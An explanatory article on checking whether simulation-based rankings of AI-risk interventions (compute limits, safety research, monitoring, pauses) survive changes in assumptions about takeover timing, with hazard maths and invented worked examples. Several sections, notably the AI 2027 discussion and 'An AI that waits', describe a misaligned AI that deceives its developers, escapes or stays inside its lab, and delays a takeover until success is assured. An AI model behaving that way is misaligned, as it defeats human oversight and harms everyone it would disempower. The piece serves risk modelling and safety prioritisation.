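# How to test whether a simulation's lever rankings are robust to its assumptions about AI takeover timing

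## What is a lever ranking, and what does a simulation assume about takeover timing?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control against the will of the people whose job is to oversee them. Nobody has observed a takeover, so researchers can't compare ways of preventing one by studying past cases. Some instead use simulations, which are sets of equations that a computer steps through time. The equations describe how AI systems become more capable, how companies react to one another, and how danger builds up. At the end, the program returns a result such as the probability of catastrophe. The researchers then change something that people could do, such as slowing research at every company, and run the program again to see how much the result changes.

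A lever is an action that modelers change in a simulation, and the outcome is the result they watch. A lever ranking orders the levers by how much each one improves that outcome.

A household that wants a smaller heating bill can compare its options in a spreadsheet that calculates the yearly bill from the size of the house, the winter temperatures and the price of gas. Suppose that insulating the loft takes $300 off the bill, a new boiler $200, and a cooler thermostat setting $100. The order of these options by savings is a lever ranking. It holds for the house in the spreadsheet, which may differ from the real one. If the family leaves the back door open half the day and the spreadsheet doesn't account for this, the ranking will omit shutting the door, and the figure for insulation may also be wrong.

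RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term environmental policy, divides a simulation exercise into four parts: levers, uncertainties outside the decision-makers' control, the relationships written into the simulation code, and the measures used to rank the results. The measures deserve more attention than they usually get, because a lever ranking always depends on the measure used, and two people who disagree about the order may only be using different measures. RAND's researchers scored their simulated futures in four ways, which differed in whether they covered the whole world or only the rich countries and whether they counted environmental damage.

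For AI, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, provides a compact example. Three competing labs (companies that build the most advanced AI) each decide how much of their computing power, or compute, to put into making AI more capable. Left to race, they put in half, and the model gives a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Lined up by their results, four of the interventions that Gan tries come out like this:

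| Lever | Catastrophe probability | Improvement on racing |
|---|---|---|
| A common limit on research, binding every lab | 6% | 69 points |
| A common limit that may delay the end point by 12 months at most | 47% | 28 points |
| Every lab spends 25% of its compute on safety research, up from 5% | 54% | 21 points |
| One lab alone slows to the pace of the first row's limit | 57% | 18 points |

The top-ranked lever is drastic, since it cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of compute. The bottom two are three points apart, so their order is much less secure than first place. Gan says explicitly that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and rests on that group's judgment. Any practical use of such a table comes mostly from how it ranks the levers.

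### Changing a number and changing the equations

A parameter is a number in a model that you can change without changing the equations. A structural assumption is a choice about which events, causes and equations the model contains. In the heating spreadsheet, the gas price is a parameter, and the omission of the door is a structural assumption. Burton, Nijsse and Salter (2025) draw the same distinction for uncertainty in *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition*, where parametric uncertainty concerns input values and structural uncertainty concerns the mismatch between a model's dynamics and those of the real system.

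A parameter exists only within some model structure. *Estimating the Health Effects of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation Strategies* gives an example from air pollution. Harm might rise in a straight line with exposure, or it might begin only above a threshold. The choice between these is structural. The height of the threshold is a parameter only in the threshold version, so varying the slope of the straight-line version can't show how a threshold would change the results.

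Timing works the same way. Gan's model covers a takeoff period, which is the time AI takes to get from one stated level of capability to a much higher one. The

 period is set at 18 months. In an appendix, Gan reruns the model with 36 months and refits several other numbers to match, but leaves the equations unchanged.

A critic might object that control will not pass to AI in a single event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes roughly that case. It describes people losing influence piece by piece, without any coordinated grab for power, as machines become the more competitive option in work, decision-making, art and even companionship. Changing the takeoff period in Gan's model can't represent this, because its equations treat the catastrophe as something that has either happened or not. A gradual model needs a new variable for the influence people still have and an equation for how it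 shrinks, including how lost influence weakens the feedback that used to protect it. The modeller also has to redefine the outcome by deciding how little influence counts as a takeover, because "the probability that it has happened by month 18" has no meaning without that threshold.

Scenarios can also combine gradual and sudden change. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes smaller disruptions that wear down society's resilience until one critical event sets off a catastrophe, so a simulation of it would need both kinds of change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts for assuming, openly or tacitly, that technological progress continues without interruption.

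Choices of this kind, about when, in what order or how gradually a takeover can occur, are timing assumptions.

In code, the line between a model's numbers and its structure is often unclear. Gan's model has a parameter, κ, for how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market. At the fitted value of 0.075 per month, a one-year lead multiplies those odds by 2.5. If κ is set to zero, the market goes to a lab at random, regardless of arrival dates, and the model no longer includes a commercial reason to race.

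The AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will automate the work of AI research, has similar settings. Part of it extrapolates the "time horizon" of AI systems, meaning the length of task, measured in human working time, that they can complete. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains, the user can choose whether that horizon grows exponentially or superexponentially, meaning that each doubling comes more easily than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from the organisation whose time-horizon data the model uses, reports that the factor behind this choice could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The note also highlights the ceiling on the model's automation curve. The AI Futures Model sets it at 105 percent by default, so the curve reaches 100 percent at some level of capability,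 and AI then does all the coding. METR's simpler model sets the ceiling at 100 percent, so automation approaches that level but never reaches it.

A sensible rule is to classify a change by its effect. If a new value adds or removes an event, a cause or a feedback loop, the change is structural, even if it looks like just a number in the settings file. Settings like this can only produce structures that someone thought to build into the simulation.

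### Takeoff, takeover and arrival dates

Discussions of AI timing conflate three things. The first is the date a milestone arrives, which METR's note calls timelines. The note distinguishes this from takeoff, the time AI then takes to go from matching the best human researchers to far surpassing them. The third is takeover, when control changes hands.

Any estimate of takeoff length should state its start and end points, because authors choose different ones. Gan measures from the Automated Coder, a system that automates machine learning engineering, to the point when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. An older report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measured from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. A two-year takeoff by one definition could be much longer or shorter by the other.

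Gan's model starts the takeoff period when the Automated Coder appears and counts the months until each lab reaches the end point. It doesn't assign a calendar date to the start, so the 75 percent is the same whether the Automated Coder appears in 2028 or 2049.

A takeover could come during a takeoff, after it, or without any rapid takeoff, since *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that incremental improvement in AI is enough. Gan's model counts danger only during the takeoff period, so it assumes that the danger ends when the period does, perhaps because a very capable AI still under control can help align its successors. That may be right, but it rules out a later takeover, such as one in month 19. This is a strong timing assumption, and readers can easily miss it because it appears as the upper limit of an integral.

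Terms also vary, so the same percentage can refer to different events in two models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds current discussion of loss of control "both diverse and divided", with related works preferring "disempowerment" or "takeover" for similar ideas. Gan's "catastrophe" includes any catastrophic failure as well as loss of control, so it is broader than takeover as defined above.

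### Hazard

Models like Gan's describe danger as a hazard, the rate at which catastrophe occurs at a given moment if it has not occurred yet. The idea comes from the study of lifetimes. Engineers call the same quantity the failure rate of a component or system, as IEEE's *Hazard Function* notes.

To get from a rate to a probability, cut the period into very short steps of length $dt$. If the hazard at time $t$ is $\lambda(t)$, the chance of getting through one step is about $1 - \lambda(t)\,dt$, which for a tiny step is nearly $e^{-\lambda(t)\,dt}$. Getting through the whole period means getting through every step, so the chances multiply and the exponents add. Their sum is the cumulative hazard:

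$$H = \int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt$$

The chance of no catastrophe is $e^{-H}$, so the probability of catastrophe is $P = 1 - e^{-H}$. If the rate is constant, $H$ is the rate times the length of the period, which gives the formula in the engineering statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute.

A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives $H = 0.01 \times 12 = 0.12$ and $P = 1 - e^{-0.12}$, or about 11 percent. The probability is less than 12 percent because a takeover can happen in a later month only if it has not already happened. The difference is small here but becomes large when the cumulative hazard is high. Gan's 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, and a lever that halved that hazard would lower the probability to 50 percent, not 37.5 percent.

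Since $P$ always rises with $H$, ranking levers by either gives the same order in a single run. Averaging each over many runs can give different orders, so "we ranked by risk" doesn't fully specify a ranking. Suppose one lever leaves $H$ at 0 in half the runs and at 3 in the other half, while a second leaves it at 1.2 every time. The second has the lower average hazard (1.2 against 1.5), but the first has a much lower average probability (48 percent against 70 percent).

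$H$ also does not show how the hazard is spread over time. Gan assigns three quarters of the hazard to the upper half of the capability scale, which racing labs cross in roughly the last 3 of their 18 months. The hazard therefore averages about 2 percent a month for the first 15 months and 35 percent a month for the last three. A flat hazard of 7.7 percent a month for all 18 months would give the same $H$ and the same headline figure of 75 percent.

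### The question to test

Let $P_i(s)$ be the catastrophe probability with lever $i$ in use under timing assumption $s$. The ranking is robust to the timing assumptions tried if, for every pair of levers $i$ and $j$, $P_i(s) - P_j(s)$ has the same sign under all of them. The probability with no lever does not affect the ranking, because under any one assumption it is the same starting point for every lever.

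Whether a lever ranking holds up is a separate question from whether the catastrophe probability does, and the answers can differ. Gan reruns the model with the racing probability refitted to 25 percent instead of 75, which changes the amount of danger rather than its timing but still illustrates the difference. The common limit still has a much lower catastrophe probability than racing, at 4 percent against 25, so that order holds. But the order of two thought experiments reverses. One removes the commercial contest, and the other makes each lab count all the danger that its own research adds for everyone. In the 75 percent case, removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common limit, and making labs count the full danger closes 61 percent. In the 25 percent case, the figures are 69 and 80 percent.

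In the 36-month rerun, the racing probability is again exactly 75 percent, but only because Gan refits the model to produce that figure, so the match isn't evidence of robustness. The rerun can still change how the levers compare, and timing results are most useful when reported as comparisons between levers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses the same AI Futures Project scenario, does this for its own 36-month check: all but one of its main comparisons keep their direction. However, the check changes only a timing value and doesn't test a gradual takeover.

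## Why can a timing assumption change the order of the levers?

Most levers work better at some times than at others. Extra monitoring helps for as long as it is funded, while research does little at first and more once it has produced results. A timing assumption determines how much of the danger falls in the months when a given lever is working. Two modelers who agree on the total danger and on what each lever does in each month can therefore rank the levers in opposite orders if they assume different timing.

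### A worked example

This is an invented example, and its numbers don't estimate anything real. The period lasts 36 months. With no lever in use the cumulative hazard is 0.693, so the catastrophe probability is $1 - e^{-0.693}$, or 50 percent. Three modelers accept that total but disagree about when the danger comes:

- *Early*: all of it falls in months 0 to 12, at 5.8 percent a month.
- *Even*: it falls evenly over months 0 to 36, at 1.9 percent a month.
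- *Late*: all of it falls in months 24 to 36, at 5.8 percent a month.

They compare three levers. A monitoring surge assigns many more people to watch what AI systems do. It halves the hazard for the first 12 months, until the money runs out and the hazard returns to normal. Safety research multiplies the hazard by $e^{-0.03t}$, with $t$ in months, leaving 70 percent of it at month 12, 49 percent at month 24 and 34 percent at month 36. Hardening, meaning better security on the computers that an AI system might try to seize, cuts the hazard by a quarter throughout.

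The surge's effect is the easiest to calculate. If the danger comes early, the surge covers all of it and halves the cumulative hazard to 0.347, for a catastrophe probability of 29.3 percent. If the danger comes evenly, a third of the hazard (0.231) falls in the first 12 months. The surge halves that third and leaves the other 0.462 unchanged, so the total is 0.578 and the probability is 43.9 percent. If the danger comes late, the surge ends a year before the danger begins, so the probability stays at 50 percent.

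The research multiplier changes from month to month, so the calculation needs its average over the window, from month $a$ to month $b$, in which the hazard falls:

$$\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b e^{-0.03t}\,dt = \frac{e^{-0.03a} - e^{-0.03b}}{0.03\,(b-a)}$$

The average is 0.8398 for early, 0.6115 for even and 0.4088 for late. Multiplying each by 0.693 gives cumulative hazards of 0.582, 0.424 and 0.283. For hardening the cumulative hazard is $0.75 \times 0.693 = 0.520$ under all three assumptions. The catastrophe probabilities are:

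| Lever | Early | Even | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring surge | 29.3% | 43.9% | 50.0% |
| Safety research | 44.1% | 34.5% | 24.7% |
| Hardening | 40.5% | 40.5% | 40.5% |

The late column reverses the order in the early column. The surge goes from best to useless, research goes from worst to best, and hardening stays in the middle.

The even column has the same order as the late column, with smaller gaps (hardening beats the surge by 3.4 points instead of 9.5). A modeler who tried only those two assumptions would report a stable ranking. The baseline would not show that the order can change either, since it is 50 percent in every case.

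### The general rule

Let $m_i(t)$ be the multiplier of lever $i$: the fraction of the baseline hazard that remains at time $t$ when the lever is in use. A multiplier of 1 means no effect, and 0 means no danger. The cumulative hazard with the lever is

$$H_i = \int_0^T \lambda(t)\, m_i(t)\, dt = H\,\bar m_i$$

where $\bar m_i$ is the average of the multiplier, with each moment weighted by the share of the baseline hazard that falls there. If two timing assumptions have the same total $H$, they differ only in those weights.

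A constant multiplier has the same average whatever the weights, so hardening scores 40.5 percent in all three cases. Statisticians call this proportional hazards. The assumption is convenient but probably too generous to real security work, because attackers find new ways in and older defences become less effective. If hardening decayed, its multiplier would rise over time and it would do worse the later the danger came. Levers that accumulate, such as research, have a falling multiplier and do better when the danger comes later.

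Whether a temporary lever works better against early or late danger depends on when somebody uses it. If the modelers moved the surge to months 24 to 36, its three results would reverse order, becoming 50.0, 43.9 and 29.3 percent.

The rule also shows which pairs of levers can never change places. If one multiplier is lower than another at every moment, its weighted average is lower under every timing assumption. The order can reverse only if the two curves cross, as all three pairs do in the example. The surge is stronger than both alternatives until month 12 and weaker afterwards, and research overtakes hardening at about month 9.6. If hardening cut the hazard by 70 percent instead of a quarter, its multiplier of 0.3 would be below the other two for all 36 months, and it would rank first under every timing assumption. Plotting the multipliers takes a few minutes and shows which comparisons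 need a timing test. It doesn't show the switching point, the value of the timing assumption at which two levers tie.

Safety research is an accumulating lever of this sort in Gan's model. It builds a stock of knowledge, $S$, which multiplies the hazard by $e^{-S}$. At the labs' usual safety share of 5 percent of compute, the stock grows by 0.086 a month. Raising the share to 25 percent makes the stock grow about 1.6 times as fast. If nothing else changed, the extra knowledge would reduce the hazard to 85 percent of its baseline at month 3 and 45 percent at month 15. Most of the hazard in Gan's model comes in the last three months of the takeoff period, when this lever is strongest. If the same hazard had come in the first three months, the same spending would have reduced it very little.

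Under this rule, doubling the baseline hazard in every month doubles $H_i$ for every lever, so it doesn't change their order. In this simple setting, only the timing of the danger can reorder the levers, not the amount. Gan's two thought experiments could still swap ranks in the 25 percent case, because the labs in that model choose their speed partly by how much danger they face. A change in the total danger therefore changes the labs' behaviour, which changes the multipliers.

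### Levers that start too late

Suppose the researchers in the invented example need a year to hire people and start work, so their multiplier stays at 1 until month 12 and then begins to fall. If the danger comes early, research has no effect and the catastrophe probability is 50 percent. If it comes late, research is still the best lever, at 33.4 percent. But under the even assumption, the delay raises the probability with research from 34.5 to 42.9 percent, and research drops from first place to behind hardening.

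A lever that starts in the middle of the dangerous period can act only on the hazard still to come. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calculates the effect for a pause in capability development during which safety research continues. The benefit of a month's pause is the knowledge it adds multiplied by the hazard still ahead, but the pause also adds a month of exposure to the AI that already exists. At the start of the 18-month takeoff period, a month of research adds 0.086 to the stock of knowledge and the cumulative hazard ahead is 1.386, so the benefit is 0.119. Subtracting 0.002 for the extra exposure leaves a net benefit of 0.117. The net benefit shrinks as the months pass, and a pause that begins after month 15.9 adds risk, because the existing AI is already dangerous by then and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

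A later pause may work better than an earlier one, because stronger AI might make safety research more productive and methods developed on weak systems might not carry over to strong ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause that also moves the idle research compute into safety. If productivity triples over the takeoff period, the best start is still month 0. If half of the knowledge becomes obsolete over that period, the best start is month 2.1, but the gain over starting at month 0 is negligible. With both changes, the best start is month 9.2, and a pause then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause.

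In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches a similar preference for late pauses through a different argument, which counts only the interests of people alive today. For many parameter settings, he favours moving quickly to general AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Over longer periods, a lever's rank can depend on whether it has time to take effect before AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares worlds in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Outreach to school and college students looks much less valuable in the 2027 world than in the others, because the students won't have had time to do anything. Detailed plans built on techniques that are ready now look most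 valuable in the 2027 world. These are judgments, not simulation results, but they follow the same pattern as the invented example, with outreach in place of research and ready-made plans in place of the surge. Ord, writing about existential risk work in general, also finds reasons to do some kinds of work earlier and others later.

A small calculation in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) shows how much can depend on whether a lever accumulates. It compares extra safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. In one model, today's work doesn't affect how much work other people do later. With the median estimates Cotton-Barratt collected from colleagues, work on the early scenario is then about three times as valuable as work on the later one, mainly because so few people would have time to work on it. In the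 other model, today's work attracts more work, which attracts more again, and work on the later scenario is about 1.5 times as valuable.

Both models use the same estimate of how likely the two scenarios are, so the reversal comes entirely from how they model the benefits of the work. Each quantity rests on only five to eight guesses, and the 2015 view of AI arrival dates is out of date. Cotton-Barratt himself says that replacing one person's estimates with another's might change the conclusion.

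### Levers that move the danger

The levers in the invented example don't change the timetable. Other levers work by changing it, including the common research limit that ranks first in Gan's results. A modeler can still integrate the hazard for these levers, but one that slows development needs its own hazard curve and end date rather than the baseline curve shared by the others.

Slowing down has opposing effects on the danger, which Gan's model separates into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from having AI of a given capability in use and builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from training more capable AI and builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. A slower lab takes the same steps but spends more months at each level, which adds state hazard. It also reaches each level with more safety knowledge, which lowers both hazards.

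If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing development would only add exposure to risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calculates this case for two rules that each delay development by up to a year. Minimum compute shares for customers and safety research, which reduce capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, raise the catastrophe probability by 5.4 points. A rule that makes labs do their research with the AI they had 21 months earlier raises it by 16.8 points. The second rule raises the risk more because it adds time late in the takeoff period, when the AI in use is most dangerous.

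That conclusion about late delay assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the danger continues, knowledge gained near the end of the period protects against it afterwards, so a late delay can be worthwhile.

A pause can reduce risk even when nobody learns anything from it. The supply of compute keeps growing while a lab waits, so the lab passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster once it resumes. In the same scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 of cumulative hazard during the wait and removes 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. If the pause begins after month 12.8, it raises the risk instead. The benefit also depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If it rose more steeply, the faster progress after the pause could cancel the benefit.

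Some levers have the side effect of changing how soon the danger arrives. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept the same pace. But the labs respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of compute, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. A simulation with a fixed timetable would miss that response and overstate the lever's benefit.

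A lever's effect on timing can also depend on where its resources come from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares two ways of finding extra compute for safety. If a lab takes it from customers, capability research continues as before, so every milestone arrives on its original date. If the lab takes it from capability research, the milestones arrive later, with more safety knowledge in place but more exposure along the way. A modeler who lists "more safety compute" as a single lever has to specify the source, because only taking compute from capability research changes when the danger comes.

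## Which alternative timing assumptions should be tested?

The early, even and late patterns in the invented example were arbitrary. In a full simulation, the pattern of danger over time follows from the equations for AI progress and hazard, so the modeler has to change those equations. Seven choices matter most: how long the takeoff lasts, where on the capability path the danger lies, whether it begins at a threshold, whether people lose control in one event or gradually, whether a safety solution can arrive first, whether the AI chooses when to act, and whether the danger ends at the last milestone. The modeler also has to choose how to measure time, because the only effect of some levers is to provide more of it.

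### How long the takeoff lasts

A longer takeoff stretches the capability curve. If the total hazard stays the same, a longer takeoff helps levers that accumulate or take a long time to start, while a shorter one helps levers that work from the first day. Stretching the invented example's even pattern from 36 to 72 months lowers the catastrophe probability with safety research from 34.5 to 24.7 percent. With the monitoring surge, the probability rises from 43.9 to 47.0 percent.

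Forecasters disagree widely about how long AI would take to go from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, gives a 30 percent chance that this takes less than a year and a 60 percent chance that it takes less than three. With his parameters, the model gave only 26 and 43 percent. Lifland raised both figures, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy.

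According to the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, the group's model now simulates the training run that has to happen before a software improvement takes effect, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, caps each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or not at all, with equal chances. He also sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, to allow for delays that the equations omit. He counts takeoff as ending when AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which comes before superintelligence.

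An even faster scenario is the "discontinuous take-off", which the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, defines as going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. A fast takeoff may also not happen at all. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether better AI software could keep accelerating AI progress without more chips or human researchers. It does so in 49 percent of the simulated draws, but the calculation ignores shortages of compute for training and for experiments, either of which could stop the acceleration.

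Given this spread, 6 months, 18 months, 3 years and 10 years are sensible test values for the period from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, with one month as an extreme case.

Two takeoffs of the same length can have different shapes. The AI Futures Project describes the shape by comparing how long successive doublings of AI's speed-up of AI research take. In its older model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of its December 2025 model, each would take 1.2 times as long as the one before if improvements in research judgment were the only driver, although doublings get shorter in 38 percent of the model's simulations. Suppose a 36-month takeoff contains ten doublings. The last five take 5 months at a ratio of 0.7, 18 months at a ratio of 1, and 26 months at a ratio of 1.2. If most of the danger comes from the AI developed during those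 last five doublings, the shape determines how long people have to respond to it.

A ratio below 1 can't continue forever, since the doublings would soon take no time at all. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the limit to the "generation time", the time taken by one cycle of AI helping to build better AI. Capability can approach a vertical line on the graph only if the generation time approaches zero. If building each new system takes at least a month, progress may still be extremely fast, but it comes in steps at least a month apart. A simulation should include a minimum generation time and vary it. A legal speed limit on capability gains could then work by raising that minimum.

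### Where the danger lies and how it begins

In most simulations it makes sense to tie the hazard to capability, writing $\lambda(t) = h(c(t))$, where $c$ is capability and $h$ gives the hazard at each level. Changing $h$ moves the danger to a higher or lower capability level. A lower level brings the danger earlier, which favours monitoring over research, as in the invented example.

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, shows how hard it is to pick one point at which the takeover hazard starts. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's AI is at first too weak for its goals to matter much. It then learns to say what sounds good, later develops aims that its developers don't want, and finally plans how to deceive them. A modeler could reasonably start the hazard at either of the last two stages. Lifland calls alignment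 (how well the AI's goals match what its developers intended) one of the hardest parts to predict, and says the scenario's outcome partly reflects the team's median view before they began. Because that view is a guess, modelers have good reason to test more than one starting point.

The function $h$ can rise smoothly, or it can stay at zero up to some threshold and then jump. A threshold favours levers that keep AI below it.

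We can see how much by adding a fourth lever to the invented example, a cap that holds capability at two thirds of the scale from month 24 to month 36. Without the cap, capability rises in a straight line over the 36 months. If danger begins just above two thirds, the cap reduces the catastrophe probability to zero. If the hazard instead rises in proportion to capability, with the same total of 0.693 when nobody uses a lever, the cap leaves a cumulative hazard of 0.616 and a catastrophe probability of 46.0 percent. Hardening gives a probability of 40.5 percent in both cases, so the cap ranks above hardening under the first assumption and below it under the second.

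### Gradual loss and races

A gradual loss of control needs an equation for $x$, the share of influence people still have. A simple invented version is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,x(1-x) - a$$

where $a$ is the rate at which people lose influence to AI and $r$ sets how quickly their institutions can win it back. Recovery is fastest at $x = 1/2$, where it equals $r/4$. If $a$ stays below $r/4$, influence falls from its starting value of 1 and settles somewhere above one half. If $a$ stays above $r/4$, it falls all the way to zero. A lever that cuts the loss rate from $0.30r$ to $0.24r$ therefore prevents the takeover, while a larger cut from $0.40r$ to $0.30r$ only postpones it. To get a probability, the modeler draws $a$ and $r$ at random and counts the runs in which $x$ falls below a stated level. This version favours lasting levers and levers that strengthen institutions. A monitoring surge that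 ends after a year does little.

Gradual and sudden models can also differ in the AI's route to takeover. The misaligned AI in *AI 2027* stays inside the company that built it. Lifland says in the AXRP interview that it stays because the leading companies control most of the chips, an escaped AI might get caught, and the company and then the government come to rely on AI for their most important decisions. Better security against escape would do little to block that route, but limiting which decisions people hand to AI might help a lot. Lifland also thinks the case for escaping is strongest when an AI can't pass its goals on to its successor, so a modeler has good reason to include both staying and escaping.

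So far nothing ends the danger except the end of the period. Suppose a reliable method of aligning AI can arrive first and end it. If catastrophe has hazard $\lambda$ and the solution arrives at rate $\sigma$, both constant, the chance that catastrophe comes first is

$$P = \int_0^\infty \lambda e^{-(\lambda+\sigma)t}\,dt = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma}$$

When $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ are both 2 percent a month, $P$ is 50 percent. Halving $\lambda$ or doubling $\sigma$ lowers it to 33 percent. Halving both rates leaves $P$ at 50 percent and only delays the outcome. A lever therefore lowers $P$ only to the extent that it slows the danger relative to the safety work, which favours safety research and limits that apply only to capability research.

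The rates can vary over time. Ord expects AI that improves AI to speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as safety research and society's ability to respond. In that case, $\lambda$ would grow faster than $\sigma$ during the takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks alignment is probably solvable "but not in three months", according to a summary of an interview with him, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A modeler who shares that view would set $\sigma$ close to zero for at least the first few months.

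### An AI that waits

A hazard makes the takeover date random, but an AI that wanted to take over might wait until it expected to succeed. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the takeover comes in 2030, though Lifland puts the point of no return in late 2027. In between, the AI directs the building of robots and factories until it no longer needs people. It loses little by waiting because it already has the situation under control. Lifland admits that he and his coauthors didn't think much about the exact length of the gap.

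A modeler who dates the danger by the visible takeover would count safety work done in 2028 and 2029 as useful, although in the scenario it comes too late. The same mistake could change the ranking in the invented example. Suppose visible takeovers happen in months 24 to 36, as in the late pattern, but each follows a point of no return 24 months earlier. The levers then have to work in months 0 to 12, so the ranking matches the early pattern's, with the monitoring surge first and safety research last.

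To represent this, the equations need two dates, with levers affecting only the first, and a rule for how the AI decides to act, for example once its chance of success passes 95 percent. A lever can then change the AI's decision. Closer monitoring might make the AI wait longer, which gives people more time to discover its goals, or it might make the AI act early if it expects to lose its chance. Because the direction is unclear, the test should include both versions. Tools that detect hidden goals become more useful in either version, since an AI that is waiting gives few other signs.

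### Whether the danger ends

The simulation can extend the danger past the last milestone by raising the upper limit of the integral, or by letting the hazard fade slowly instead of stopping it there. This makes permanent protections and accumulated knowledge more valuable relative to temporary levers.

A less obvious version of this choice is whether the simulation stops on a date or at a capability level. The cap delays the end of the capability path from month 36 to month 48. A simulation that stops at month 36 never counts the last third of the path, while one that runs until capability reaches the top of the scale does. The cap's catastrophe probability depends heavily on which of these the modeler chose:

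| How danger begins | Stop at month 36 | Stop at the top of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| At a threshold | 0% | 50% |
| Smoothly | 46% | 63% |

Hardening scores 40.5 percent in all four cases, so the cap beats it only in the case that combines a threshold with a fixed stopping date. In the bottom right cell, the cap is worse than doing nothing because it adds a year of exposure and nobody uses that year for anything.

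### The choice of clock

A simulation can use calendar time or AI capability as its clock, and some models use the amount of AI labour or research effort. This choice determines which levers can have any effect.

Suppose all the danger comes from gaining capability, with $q(c)$ as the danger per unit gained and a lever's multiplier $m(c)$ also depending only on capability. Then

$$H = \int q(c)\,m(c)\,dc$$

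and time appears nowhere in it. A government could delay superintelligence by ten years and $H$ would stay the same, even if the delay would be very useful in reality. Fixing the hazard to calendar dates causes the opposite problem. Slowing AI down then has no effect either, because the danger arrives on schedule whatever AI can do by that date.

A lever that only adds calendar time can matter only if something else in the model depends on calendar time. Safety research by humans is the obvious candidate. The threshold case, again stopped at the top of the scale, can be rerun with the invented example's safety research, which reduces the hazard each month. With research alone, the probability of takeover is 24.7 percent. Adding the 12-month cap gives research another year to build up before the danger begins, which lowers the probability to 17.9 percent. If safety progress depends only on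 AI capability, perhaps because AI does nearly all of the research, the cap leaves the probability at 24.7 percent. Law-making, hiring and building secure data centres could also depend on calendar time, as could the AI's own factory building, which would count against a delay.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that presents a recommended course of action, has the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Lifland has separately sketched a simple alignment model in which success depends on the quality of leaders' decisions and on the ratio of alignment compute to the compute that full-speed capability work would use. If a modeler reads that ratio as a share at each stage, ten extra years with the same share don't improve the odds of success. If alignment compute adds up over the years, the delay helps a lot. Neither reading is obviously wrong, but they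 would give the delay, which is *AI 2040*'s main lever, very different ranks.

Levers that take years to prepare need to be tested across a range of arrival dates for the Automated Coder as well as a range of takeoff lengths. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo 2026) reports that in the first months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. In August, Halstead gave a 60 percent chance of arrival by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. Lifland's December 2025 forecast had long tails, with a 10 percent chance of arrival by mid 2027 and a 10 percent chance of arrival after 2085.

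Since August the group has made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. That suits a test of levers, because if the forecasts already allowed for government slowdowns, a modeler who added a slowdown as a lever would be counting slowdowns twice.

The tests should vary arrival date and takeoff length separately. In the December 2025 model, early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff. Kokotajlo isn't sure that's right, because the computing power accumulated by a later arrival date could make takeoff extremely fast.

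### What evidence could separate the assumptions

The most useful measurement for estimating the length of takeoff may be the rate at which AI software becomes more efficient, getting more work out of the same chips. Tadepalli estimates that knowing this rate would resolve 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether a self-sustaining acceleration happens, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. The acceleration occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. Another useful measurement is how good AI is at choosing and interpreting experiments. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast this skill improves after seeing work towards a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research.

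Kokotajlo was less hopeful in December 2025. He expected little evidence about takeoff speeds within a year, and thought that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any parameter's value. If he's right, alternative model structures will need testing for some time. None of these measurements would show where on the path the danger lies, or whether an AI would wait before attempting takeover.

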